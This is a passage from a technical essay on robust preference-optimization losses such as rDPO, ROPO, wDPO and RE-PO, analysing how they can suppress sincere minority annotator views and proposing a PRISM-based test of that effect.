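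This argument's weak point is the proof's assumption that the true reward is higher for whichever response more than half of people prefer. That makes a minority's preferences mistaken by definition, so the minority can't lose anything by being overruled. The proof also compares the trained model with its starting point, not with DPO. It further assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic because people make more mistakes when two responses are similar. Sincere disagreement is also unevenly spread, so a flip rate that suits a dataset overall may be far too high for its most contested pairs.

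### Methods that single out suspect labels

The losses described so far apply the same formula to every label. Other methods try to identify the wrong labels and then remove, weaken or reverse them. Their usual evidence that a label is wrong is that the partly trained model predicts the opposite preference.

After its first round of training, ROPO normally removes the 20% of labels with the highest losses. If a dataset consisted of pairs like the Malaysian one, the labels for 1963 would all have higher losses than the labels for 1957, and the filter would remove all the labels for 1963. When Liang and colleagues tested the filter by swapping labels at random, 60% of the labels it removed were ones they had swapped. The other 40% were labels they had left alone, and some of those may have been sincere.

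ROPO's filter can discard important prompts, so the method replaces each pair it removes. The model writes new responses to the same prompt, and ROPO forms candidate pairs in which one of the two original responses beats a new one. It then adds the candidate with the lowest loss to the data, which is the one whose winner the model prefers by the largest margin. If the model ranks 1957 above 1963, that winner will always be 1957. In this example, ROPO therefore replaces a removed vote for 1963 with an extra vote for 1957.

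*wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reverses labels instead of removing them. After the first 30% of training, the method starts calculating how much the loss on each pair in a batch would fall if its label were reversed. With the DPO loss, this reduction equals the margin with its sign changed, so the method selects the labels that the model contradicts most strongly. It then gives the reversed label part or all of the weight on those pairs, up to a fixed limit per batch. From the start of training, a separate step pulls the largest losses in each batch down towards a threshold, to limit the influence of pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart.

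These steps are motivated by an experiment that used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters for three passes through the data. As the model learned to fit most pairs, a small group kept negative or near-zero margins. Eventually, fewer than 30% of the pairs supplied more than half of the gradient energy, a measure of how strongly each pair affects the update. Liu, Ma and colleagues call this a failure mode and attribute it mostly to reversed labels and ambiguous comparisons. Validation results stagnated or worsened at the same time. But the 80/20 pair shows a similar pattern without any errors. At DPO's optimum, the 20 labels for 1963 supply half of the total pull, which keeps their share at 20%. Concentrated gradients can therefore be a symptom of errors or of a minority that the training still represents.

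PLC-DPO uses a more flexible scheme that divides each label's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. Weight on "reversed" trains the model towards the response the annotator rejected, while weight on "tie" pulls the margin towards zero. The tie option could protect minorities, since a margin of zero gives each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

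In practice the tie weight hardly reacts to disagreement. *PLC-DPO* reports an average of 0.081 on MultiPref pairs where the annotators were unanimous and 0.090 on pairs where they diverged. The "reversed" weight is much larger, at 0.265 of the total in another dataset where the researchers had swapped only 5% of the labels. They caution that the weights are training signals, not an audit of the data, and that the labels they hadn't swapped may include natural errors. The method's design probably also contributes to the large weight. It compares each margin with a running average, so a label can look reversed when the model still ranks the preferred response higher, but by a smaller margin than usual.

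Reversal also accounts for much of the method's benefit. Without it, the average win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model against ordinary DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. *PLC-DPO* warns that a model that corrects labels using its own judgments may confirm its early mistakes. The precautions include a warm-up period of ordinary DPO and weaker corrections when the evidence is unclear. These help against random early errors, but after a warm-up on 80/20 data the model will already favour the majority, so its corrections will too.

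### How a consistent dissenter becomes unreliable

The method of Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, later renamed RE-PO, also uses the identity of the annotator. It assumes that there is one collective preference, and gives each annotator a reliability $\eta$, the chance that a label from that person matches it. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of $p$, the estimated chance that the label is correct is

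$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The label then counts as $w$ of a vote for the chosen response and $1-w$ of a vote for the rejected one. After each round of training, the annotator's new reliability is the average $w$ over all their labels.

Suppose someone starts with a reliability of 0.90 and always chooses responses to which the model gives a probability of 0.2. If the model stays the same, each round divides the odds that this person is reliable by four. Their reliability falls to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and then 0.03. By then, nearly all of their vote for 1963 counts as a vote for 1957. In a real run, the model would change too, and the reversed votes would lower $p$ and speed up the decline. The practical version of the algorithm updates reliability with a moving average, which slows the decline but doesn't change its direction.

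If the same 80 people disagreed with the same 20 on every pair in a dataset, the method could fit every label perfectly. It would assign the 80 a reliability of 1 and the 20 a reliability of 0, and the model would give the majority's choices a probability of 1.

An annotator who dissents only occasionally fares much better. Suppose the model gives the popular response 0.8 on every pair and an annotator picks the unpopular one on a share $d$ of pairs. Their reliability settles at $(0.8 - d)/0.6$, with a maximum of 1. Anyone who dissents on 20% of pairs or fewer therefore has a reliability of 1, and all their votes count in full, including the unusual ones. At 40%, reliability settles at 0.67, and a vote for an unpopular response counts one-third for it and two-thirds against it. An annotator from Sabah who shares the majority's judgments except on a few regional questions could be safer with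 this method than with the sigmoid loss. Annotators are most at risk if they dissent on many subjects or if their assigned prompts are mostly contested.

Cao and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly calibrated model, the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability. This is consistent with the example of the twenty, because "reliability" here means agreement with the collective preference. In their 2025 paper, they accept that many disagreements are legitimate but treat them as "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that seeks a single preference model. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *RE-PO*, no longer mentions plural values. It attributes noise to errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile annotators, although the method still estimates whether each label is correct.

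Group-robust objectives instead use identity to try to protect minority groups during training, but *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they require knowing how people divide into groups.

### When pairs share a model and training stops early

A real model uses the same parameters to produce the margins for all pairs, so the label on one pair affects the margins on others. Many preference datasets have just one label per pair, so $q$ for any single pair is either 0 or 1. If the model could fit each pair separately, training would push the margin further and further towards that annotator's choice. In practice, $q$ is the minority's share among pairs that the model doesn't tell apart.

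Shared parameters can therefore help a minority if the input indicates when the minority's view applies. If annotators from Sabah and Sarawak write their own prompts and mention Borneo, the model could learn to prefer 1963 for those prompts and 1957 for the rest. Among the Borneo prompts, 1963 would be the majority answer, so even the sigmoid loss would favour it after enough training.

But training may stop before the model reaches that fit. Suppose the model first learns to prefer 1957 by a margin of 4 on every prompt about independence. Each label for 1963 then produces a gradient of 0.98 on the margin under DPO, but only 0.018 under the sigmoid loss, about 56 times less, because the sigmoid loss is nearly flat where the model strongly contradicts a label. If training with the sigmoid loss stops soon afterwards, the model will rank 1957 first even on prompts where almost every annotator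 chose 1963. The defence that the ranking never changes is therefore true of the free fit but not of an unfinished run with shared parameters.

ROPO's small DPO component matters more here than it did in the table. At the same margin, ROPO's loss pulls with a strength of 0.31, and the pull never falls below about a quarter of its peak, however strongly the model contradicts the label. The filter may still remove the Borneo labels, since they would have some of the highest losses in the dataset. wDPO and PLC-DPO might reverse those labels.

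Regularization, meaning any penalty on large changes to the model, makes these results less extreme. If a penalty of $0.005m^2$ is added to the loss for the 80/20 pair, the sigmoid loss settles at a minority probability of about 0.05 instead of zero, and ordinary DPO settles at 0.21 instead of 0.20. The penalty narrows the gap between the two losses, but the minority probability under the sigmoid loss is still only about a quarter of its value under DPO.

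Stopping early has a similar effect. At a margin of zero, DPO pulls on every label with a strength of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid loss. With $e = 0.1$, the strength is 0.4 for conservative DPO and 0.625 for rDPO. Each loss treats all labels alike at this stage, so switching between them is much like changing the speed of training. The differences in the table emerge only as margins grow.

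Nishimori and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters for one pass through each of two datasets, and gave rDPO the exact share of labels they had flipped. Its win rates were within about half a percentage point of DPO's at every noise level, even though the free fits are far apart. The runs were long enough for the choice of loss to matter, since the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on one dataset and 5.2 on the other when 40% of labels were flipped. Win rates also measure the general quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about margins on disputed pairs.

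### From fitted preferences to generated answers

Training multiplies the odds of generating 1957 over 1963 by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, so a model's answers can be far more lopsided than its fitted preferences. The next table shows how often a model would answer 1963 if it gave only these two responses, and gave them equally often before training.

| Loss | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
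|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 33% | 19% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Conservative DPO, $e = 0.1$ | 26% | 11% | 1 in 35,000 |
| Ordinary DPO | 20% | 6% | 1 in 1 million |
| rDPO, $e = 0.1$ | 12.5% | 2% | 1 in 280 million |
| Dr. DPO, $b = 2$ | 6% | 0.4% | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

Nishimori and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for every method they compared. At that value, ordinary DPO all but removes the minority's answer, and even the losses that preserve more of the minority's preference leave it very rare. The ramp loss, despite a fitted probability of 0.27, leaves 1963 with a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Someone who asked the question a thousand times would probably never see 1963 from the DPO model or from any model whose loss gives it a lower fitted probability, so the generated answers would look the same even though the fitted preferences differ widely.

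These figures apply most directly to short answers. A model generates a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a millionfold change in relative odds averages about 15% per token. Training can make one paragraph about 1963 a million times less likely relative to the competing response, and the model can still generate other wordings that mention 1963.

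With long responses, a robust loss could also change what the model generates even at $\beta = 0.1$. The starting model may give one long text a far higher probability than another because of its style or length. If it gives the 1963 response 10 million times the probability of the 1957 response, ordinary DPO's millionfold change in the odds still leaves the 1963 response about 10 times as likely. rDPO with $e = 0.1$ changes the odds by a factor of 280 million, which makes the 1957 response about 28 times as likely as the 1963 response.

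## What counts as suppressing a minority view

Suppose a model trained with a robust loss is less likely to prefer 1963 than one trained with ordinary DPO. The robust loss could be overriding the annotators who chose 1963, correcting their mistakes, or doing some of each.

Some loss of influence is unavoidable when one model serves many people. If the model gives a single answer to the question about Malaysia's independence, somebody will not get the answer they prefer, whatever loss function was used in training, including ordinary DPO's.

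Another part of the drop in probability may be desirable because it comes from removing errors. In the mixed pool, misclicks raise 1963's share of the votes from 12.5% to 20%. With the right flip rate, rDPO lowers the fitted probability of 1963 from 0.20 to 0.125, which removes only the effect of the misclicks and doesn't suppress anyone's view.

Any fall beyond what corrects errors is added suppression. In the same pool, Dr. DPO with $b = 2$ lowers the fitted probability from 0.20 to 0.06. Slightly more than half of that fall corrects errors, and the rest is suppression. If all 20 votes had been sincere, the whole fall would be suppression, even though the labels and the trained model would be identical.

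### Four measures and what they miss

To compare possible measures, suppose that all 100 annotators are sincere and that 30 of them come from Sabah and Sarawak. Of these 30, 18 chose 1963 and 12 chose 1957. The other two votes for 1963 came from the peninsula. The table shows four measures for the 30 annotators, based on the free fits calculated earlier and the assumption that new annotators from the two states would split the same way.

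| Training method | Fitted probability of 1963 | Held-out accuracy | Distance from the group's judgments | Group's labels discarded | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, $e = 0.1$ | 0.26 | 40% | 0.26 | 0% | 0.93 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.20 | 40% | 0.38 | 0% | 1.05 |
| rDPO, $e = 0.1$ | 0.125 | 40% | 0.63 | 0% | 1.30 |
| Dr. DPO, $b = 2$ | 0.06 | 40% | 1.05 | 0% | 1.72 |
| DPO after removing the 20 highest-loss labels | 0 | 40% | No limit | 60% | No limit |

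Held-out accuracy is the share of a group's judgments, outside the training data, for which the model ranks the preferred response higher. It is easy to understand, and researchers can calculate it even for PRISM, where each set of responses has one judge. But it changes only when a ranking flips. Every model in the table ranks 1957 first, so it matches the same 12 annotators. The test labels also contain errors. If 10% of them are misclicks, a model that correctly predicted every annotator's real preference would still score only 90%.

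The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

$$\sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the share of the group that prefers response $y$, and $p(y)$ is the model's fitted probability. The distance is nearly three times as large under Dr. DPO as under ordinary DPO, although accuracy is the same. Measuring this distance requires several judgments of each item from the same group. This is a problem for Community Alignment, because dividing its ten annotators among several groups leaves only a few in each. The distance also counts every label as a real preference, so a model that reproduced the group's misclicks would get a perfect score.

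*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* proposes a similar measure, "pluralism fidelity", for the answers a model generates. That version is less useful for detecting added suppression because, when $\beta$ is 0.1, ordinary DPO already gives 1963 a probability of about one in a million. The generated answers are therefore far from the group's 60/40 split under every method in the table.

The share of a group's labels that a method discards takes the least work to measure because it needs no test data. In the last row, the filter removes 60% of the labels from Sabah and Sarawak but only 3% of those from the peninsula. However, Dr. DPO discards no labels and still cuts the fitted probability of 1963 by 70%. For a loss that reweights labels, a researcher could compare the groups' total weights instead, but neither measure shows whether the discarded or down-weighted labels were mistakes.

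Worst-group loss is the average prediction loss, $-\log p$, for whichever group the model fits worst. It reveals a poor fit for that group even when the overall average is good, but it can't reveal harm to the second-worst group. A high value may also come from disagreement within the group. The 30 annotators disagree among themselves, so even a model trained only for them would have a loss of 0.67. Subtracting this minimum gives what *Selbstzweck* calls "minority regret", except that the paper defines it in terms of utility. With this loss, the subtraction gives exactly the distances in the table.

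Shirali and colleagues prove that preference data cannot show which group gets the lowest reward. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave its choices unchanged but might move it from worst off to best off. A prediction loss avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between rewards.

### Borda count and the offended minority

All these measures compare a robust loss with ordinary DPO, which has its own way of combining people's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified it as the Borda count, a voting rule. In an election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them on every ballot. For a set $A$ of responses, the equivalent is

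$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b)$$

which is the average chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to an alternative. The theorem states that a Bradley–Terry reward model, fitted to unlimited comparisons with every pair equally common, ranks responses in order of their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO.

Borda count gives little weight to how strongly people feel. If each person has a definite ranking, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people. Someone who ranks a response last pulls the average down by the same amount whether they mildly dislike it or cannot stand it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore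 makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who need the grant to pay for college.

Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example with two responses. Nine-tenths of people slightly prefer the second response, giving it a reward of 1 and the first a reward of 0.5. The remaining tenth also give the first response 0.5, but they find the second one offensive and give it −10. Its average reward is

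$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.1$$

so average reward ranks the offensive response last. DPO ranks it first. A member of the majority chooses it with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the offended people almost never do, so it wins about 56% of comparisons. The Borda counts are 0.53 and 0.47, because the formula also compares each response with itself and counts that as a half. Changing the −10 to −100 would make no difference, since the offended annotators already reject the response every time.

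With the same rewards, ranking by average reward would put the offensive response last whenever more than about 4.5% of people were offended, while DPO would put it last only if more than about 20% were.

Most of the minority labels here come from people in the majority. Out of 100 labels, 44 favour the inoffensive response, but only ten of those come from the offended tenth. The other 34 come from the majority, whose choices are inconsistent because their preference is slight. A robust loss that reduces the weight of the less common label would mostly be correcting that inconsistency, but it would still make things worse for the offended group. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives the two responses equally often, ordinary DPO generates the offensive response 92% of the time and Dr. DPO with $b = 2$ does so 99% of the time. Ordinary DPO's compromise between the groups already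 ranks the offensive response higher, so only the increase from 92% to 99% is added suppression.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how bad this compromise can be. With utilities between 0 and 1, the average utility of the best response is at most

$$\left(\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner, where $k$ is the reward gap that corresponds to the full range of utility. If $k$ is 1, so that nobody prefers any response by more than 73 to 27, the limit is 1.17 and Borda count is nearly as good as average utility. With the offended group's gap of 10.5, it is about 28. The actual ratio in the example is 2.3, if each person's less preferred response counts as zero.

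Average reward is not obviously a better standard than Borda count. It lets a small group overrule everyone else if its members feel strongly enough, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Researchers also cannot recover the average from anonymous labels. But Borda count is not neutral, because it depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 questions it could change the winner. A fair comparison between a robust loss and DPO therefore has to use the same pairs for both.

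### When discarding labels helps a minority

Discarding a minority's labels can be the opposite of suppressing its view, as another theorem by Shirali and colleagues shows. They assume several equally common types of user, with one representative of each type labelling every pair. If there are more than three types, a direct loss (one that, like DPO's, needs no separate reward model) can converge on the policy with the best average reward only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on a pair's content only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to its responses.

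To see how this could work, divide the population in the previous example into ten types, nine with the majority's rewards and one with the offended group's. All ten representatives will choose the inoffensive response on about 1.6 pairs in 10,000, when the nine happen to go against their slight preference. They will all choose the offensive response on about 4 pairs in 10 million. The ratio is about 403, or $e^6$, and 6 is the sum of the ten reward gaps in favour of the inoffensive response:

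$$10.5 - 9 \times 0.5 = 6$$

Dividing by ten gives 0.6, exactly the difference between the average rewards of 0.5 and −0.1. Shirali and colleagues' loss uses this fact by applying the DPO loss only to the unanimous pairs, with the margin multiplied by the number of types. In the example, it discards all but one pair in 6,400, and the fitted probability of the offended group's preferred response rises from 0.44 under DPO to 0.65.

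The relative frequency of the two unanimous outcomes depends only on the total of the reward gaps across types. How often mixed pairs occur also depends on how the gaps are distributed among the types, so mixed pairs are not useful to such a loss.

Shirali and colleagues tested the idea by giving a public set of chatbot responses simulated labels from three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. DPO on ordinary labels ranked responses in order of average reward in 67.4% of test cases, and the loss that uses only unanimous labels did so in 71.7%. The simulation redrew the three types' labels for each pair until they agreed, so it never had to discard a pair. Real annotators would not relabel a pair hundreds of times, so most of the data would be lost. As a practical alternative, the team suggests training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling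 the pairs before running DPO. This keeps every label but requires knowing each annotator's type.

Suppression depends mainly on what happens to the majority's labels when the minority's are discarded. Shirali and colleagues' loss discards everyone's labels on a disputed pair. A filter that removes the 20 votes for 1963 and keeps the 80 for 1957 discards far fewer labels, but it leaves the minority with no influence on the pair. The share of labels discarded is therefore a useful warning, but evidence of suppression has to come from the trained model's fit.

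### The argument that suppression is wrong

Even a clear case of added suppression is not automatically an injustice. The argument that it is wrong has four premises:

1. A group of annotators judges some responses differently from other people in a systematic way.
2. Its judgment is stable and informed.
3. That judgment has a claim to influence the model.
4. The robust loss reduces its influence without adequate justification.

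Some differences are clearly systematic. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49% to 48% between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and treating all races and religions equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

One objection is that such cases are unusual, since demographic profiles hardly improve predictions of individual ratings. If dissenters have little in common, training may not wrong any group. This objection holds against claims about women or older people as a whole, but it is weaker when a minority is defined by its judgments, because 20 people who share a view can have a complaint without sharing an age or ethnicity.

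Outvoted annotators have a stronger complaint if the same people keep losing. Political philosophers call a group that loses every vote a persistent minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this problem from majority tyranny, because the majority may sincerely try to treat the group well but never agree with it about what good treatment is. Thomas Christiano argues that a persistent minority is not being treated as an equal, which weakens the majority's authority over it. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule itself conflicts with political equality. Methods that estimate annotators' reliability raise a similar worry, because they barely affect annotators who dissent occasionally but can reverse nearly all the votes of one who dissents consistently. None of the four measures detects this pattern, so researchers also need to check whether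 the same annotators lose repeatedly.

### Stable views, informed views and experts

Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly can rule out slips, but it can't show that the annotator is well informed. Someone who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose his name every time. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* makes the related point that noise in human preferences is persistent and that collecting more data won't easily remove it.

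*Selbstzweck* separates legitimate variation from mistakes such as misread instructions, and attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure error. The true share could be higher, because the study it relies on had no category for careless clicks. Labels could also understate how much people disagree. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. Their review is qualitative and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

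Experts are often good judges of which views are informed on factual questions, but they can disagree with one another about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different but coherent approaches, which variously stressed safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context.

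Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. Their average ratings also differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in overall strictness, which wouldn't affect preference pairs. Still, the study is good evidence that asking experts won't always produce a single standard.

Even where experts should decide, a robust loss is a poor way to apply their judgment because it favours the more common label. When the expert and the majority of raters disagreed in DICES-350, the expert nearly always said "unsafe". In those cases, a robust loss would move the model away from both the expert and the minority of raters who also said "unsafe".

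### Preferences for harmful output

A model need not reflect every stable, informed preference. For example, an annotator may consistently prefer a response that gives instructions for making a weapon, knowing exactly what those instructions would make possible. Reducing that annotator's influence wrongs nobody, so the argument against suppression cannot apply to every minority view.

The reason to exclude this preference is the harm it would cause, however many people share it. If 60% of annotators preferred a response that demeaned a religious group, the sigmoid loss would give that response a fitted probability of 1. Philosophers who defend limits on majority rule often appeal to rights that no vote can remove. A developer can likewise write down what the model must not do and exclude labels that conflict with it, whichever side is larger. People can then dispute the rule, which is harder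 when the exclusion is a side effect of a loss function.

Keeping a record of disagreement can make a model safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues combined labels from annotators who judged helpfulness with labels from others who judged harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture ranked the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of that range. This lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than two communities, but the method does not require information about the source of disagreement.

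A more general objection is that annotators aren't entitled to have their judgments reflected in the model, because companies pay them to do a task and nobody elected them. Shirali and colleagues themselves regard a trained model as a practical tool and say it should not represent a population's collective preferences. *Selbstzweck* replies, in effect, that collecting preferences resembles running a survey. The annotators matter because they stand in for the model's users, and losing their views means serving those users worse. This argument is persuasive if the annotators resemble the users, but it is weaker for most of the countries in PRISM, which have few participants.

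### The case for one shared standard

The remaining dispute is whether a robust loss is justified in reducing a minority's influence. Defenders can argue that label errors make the model worse for everyone, including the minority, and that removing them is worth losing some sincere labels. This is reasonable when errors are common and sincere disagreement is rare, but it doesn't justify unlimited reduction. With labels split 49 to 48, as in the Malaysian survey, the sigmoid loss would let the slightly larger side determine the result entirely, and no plausible error rate would justify that.

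Safety is a better reason to reduce some groups' influence. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be preferable where a widely accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A chatbot usually can't tell what kind of person is using it, and someone in a suicidal crisis should not get a riskier answer because of who labeled the training data. A shared standard is also easier to test and enforce. These are strong reasons for fixed rules where mistakes could be deadly, but they give little support for overriding minorities on etiquette or history, and a robust loss overrides them there in the same way as on safety.

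*Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself") argues that human variation deserves protection even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. Munir and colleagues similarly call treating disagreement as noise a governance choice rather than a technical necessity. Valuing all variation for its own sake would go too far, since some disagreements come from ambiguous questions that everyone involved would be glad to clear up. *Selbstzweck* also accepts that some situations require a single decision. For these, it follows the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting judges' opinions.

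A chatbot can do something similar within one answer by giving 1957 for Malaya and explaining what happened in 1963, which might satisfy most of the 100 annotators. Preference training can favour such an answer only if annotators compare it with other responses, and each response in the original pair gave only one year.

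## How to test a robust loss on these datasets

To test a robust loss, a researcher can train two copies of a model on the same labels, one with ordinary DPO and the other with the robust loss, and then check how well each predicts the judgments of people who took no part in the training. If the robust version does worse than the DPO version for a minority but not for everyone else, it has probably lost information about that minority's preferences. The full design is a proposal, though many of its parts come from published studies.

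### Turning PRISM's scores into pairs

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) converts PRISM's scores into preference pairs in a way that suits this test. It pairs two responses only if the same person scored both at the same turn of a conversation, so one person's scores are never compared with another's. The response with the higher score is marked as preferred, however small the gap, and the prompt is the conversation up to that point. This produced 57,750 pairs from 1,394 people.

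An opening turn with four scored responses yields six pairs, while a later turn yields only one, so at least two-thirds of the 57,750 pairs must come from opening turns. In those turns, one misplaced slider can mislabel three pairs. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used 26,876 pairs from 1,391 people, about one per turn. A reasonable compromise is to train on all the pairs but test on one per turn. Participants who talk more should not count for more than others. Sana and colleagues' panel-based runs ensured this by dividing each person's total loss by their number of pairs.

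If every gap between scores counts as a preference, someone who scored two responses 61 and 60 counts as preferring the first. The researcher should repeat the analysis with only gaps of, say, ten points or more. If a robust loss harms a minority only when near-ties are included, it may be discarding weak preferences or mistakes made with the slider.

The next step is to split the data by annotator. Raj put 1,113 people with 21,474 pairs in the training set and held out 278 people with 5,402 pairs. Because no one is in both sets, the model can't appear to respect a group's views by learning the habits of particular members. It also helps to hold out a few whole conversations from people in the training set. Learning the views of dissenters who have little in common won't help the model predict new people's choices, so only these extra conversations could show that a loss had overridden those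 views.

### Training the models

All runs should start from the same model, because differences between models could easily hide the effect of a loss. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) measured how closely seven public reward models matched the opinions of PRISM's participants, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and agreement varied more between models than between demographic groups.

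The losses to compare with DPO are rDPO, Dr. DPO, the sigmoid loss, and ROPO with and without its filter. Conservative DPO is a useful check because its free fit gives a minority more than its share of influence. If it also appears to suppress minorities, the test may be measuring something other than suppression. PRISM has only one label per pair, so without further changes, a test on it can't distinguish DPO-PRO (the method from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*) from DPO.

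Sana and colleagues trained every model for the same 3,538 updates. Some runs still changed the model's parameters more than others, so they retrained those runs for fewer steps to match the size of the change. A test of robust losses needs this precaution even more, since the sigmoid loss's gradient is initially half the size of DPO's. If both runs stopped after the same number of steps, the sigmoid version might appear to suppress minority views less only because it had learned less about everyone's preferences. It is safer to save each model at several points and compare versions with similar average margins. The researcher should choose learning rates using a separate set of validation annotators, without looking at the results by group, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

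### Measuring the change in fit

Let $F_i$ be a model's fit to annotator $i$'s held-out judgments, averaged over that person's pairs. The effect of the robust loss on a group $g$ with $n_g$ members is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\left(F_i^{\text{robust}} - F_i^{\text{DPO}}\right)$$

A negative $\Delta$ for the minority is a sign that the robust loss added suppression. Comparing it with $\Delta$ for everyone else shows whether the loss simply trained a worse model.

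*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between DPO and its own loss, which lets the strength of preferences vary. It trains models with each loss on PRISM and Community Alignment and reports how the average margin changes for each demographic group. It also averages the results in two ways, weighting either every comparison or every group equally. The choice of weighting can reverse the conclusion. If 90% of comparisons come from a majority that gains one point and 10% from a minority that loses five, the average over comparisons rises by 0.4 points, but the average over groups falls by 2 points.

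The average margin is a poor measure for robust losses because many of them enlarge margins in general. If an annotator agrees with the model on 80% of pairs and every margin doubles, their average margin will usually rise, even though the margins against them on the other 20% have also doubled.

Held-out accuracy is better for deciding whether a robust loss suppresses minority views. As long as people usually give their real preferences, a model that predicts those preferences better will also match more of their labels on average, even if some labels are errors. Removing random errors therefore shouldn't lower accuracy for any group. If accuracy does fall, the robust loss has probably removed a pattern that recurs across people.

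Prediction loss, $-\log p$, can detect changes too small to flip a ranking, but it penalises a model for correctly removing noise. In the mixed pool from earlier, where misclicks raise support for 1963 from 12.5% to 20%, ordinary DPO has an average prediction loss of 0.500 on new labels from the same pool. rDPO correctly recovers the 12.5% but scores worse, at 0.523, because the new labels also contain misclicks.

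A test can handle this by multiplying all of a model's margins by the single number that best fits them to the validation annotators, and reporting prediction loss before and after. Raj proves that this kind of rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged. In the mixed pool, it would bring rDPO's estimate back to 20%. It would also completely undo Dr. DPO with $b = 2$, which doubles every freely fitted margin. No single multiplier can recover the minority's share under the sigmoid loss, because its margins grow without limit. Prediction loss before rescaling therefore measures the model as trained, and prediction loss after rescaling shows whether the model still contains the information about the minority.

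### Controls with a known answer

The original PRISM labels contain an unknown mixture of errors and sincere disagreement, so the researcher also needs training data in which the erroneous labels are known.

The simplest control is to flip 10% of the training labels at random and leave the test labels alone. On an 80/20 pair, the flips raise the minority's share to 26%, and rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.1 brings it back to 20%, which confirms that the loss works as intended. Running the same rDPO on the unflipped labels lowers the share to 12.5%. Developers face this second situation in practice, since they have to guess the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2, so it makes sense to try both ends of that range.

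Another control is a planted minority. The researcher selects 10% of the annotators and relabels their pairs to favour the more traditional response, while everyone else's labels favour the more secular one. The original PRISM responses seldom differ enough for this, so the researcher can use the more varied responses that Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated and have GPT-4o label them. GPT-4o agreed with Zhang, Milli and colleagues' own labels on 85.8% of traditional–secular comparisons in PRISM. Its mistakes add some noise to the planted labels, but the comparison between losses is still fair because every loss is trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels.

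If the researcher selects the 10% at random, the training data is practically the same as data with 10% of labels flipped, so no loss that ignores annotators' identities can do well on both.

A planted minority makes a fairer test if it consists of annotators who wrote about one subject, such as religion. The prompt then contains a clue, so a model could learn to prefer traditional responses to religious questions and secular ones elsewhere. If a model trained with DPO learns this and one trained with a robust loss doesn't, the robust loss has suppressed a view the model could have learned. Repeating the experiment with minorities of 5, 10, 20 and 40% would show how small a group has to be before its view disappears.

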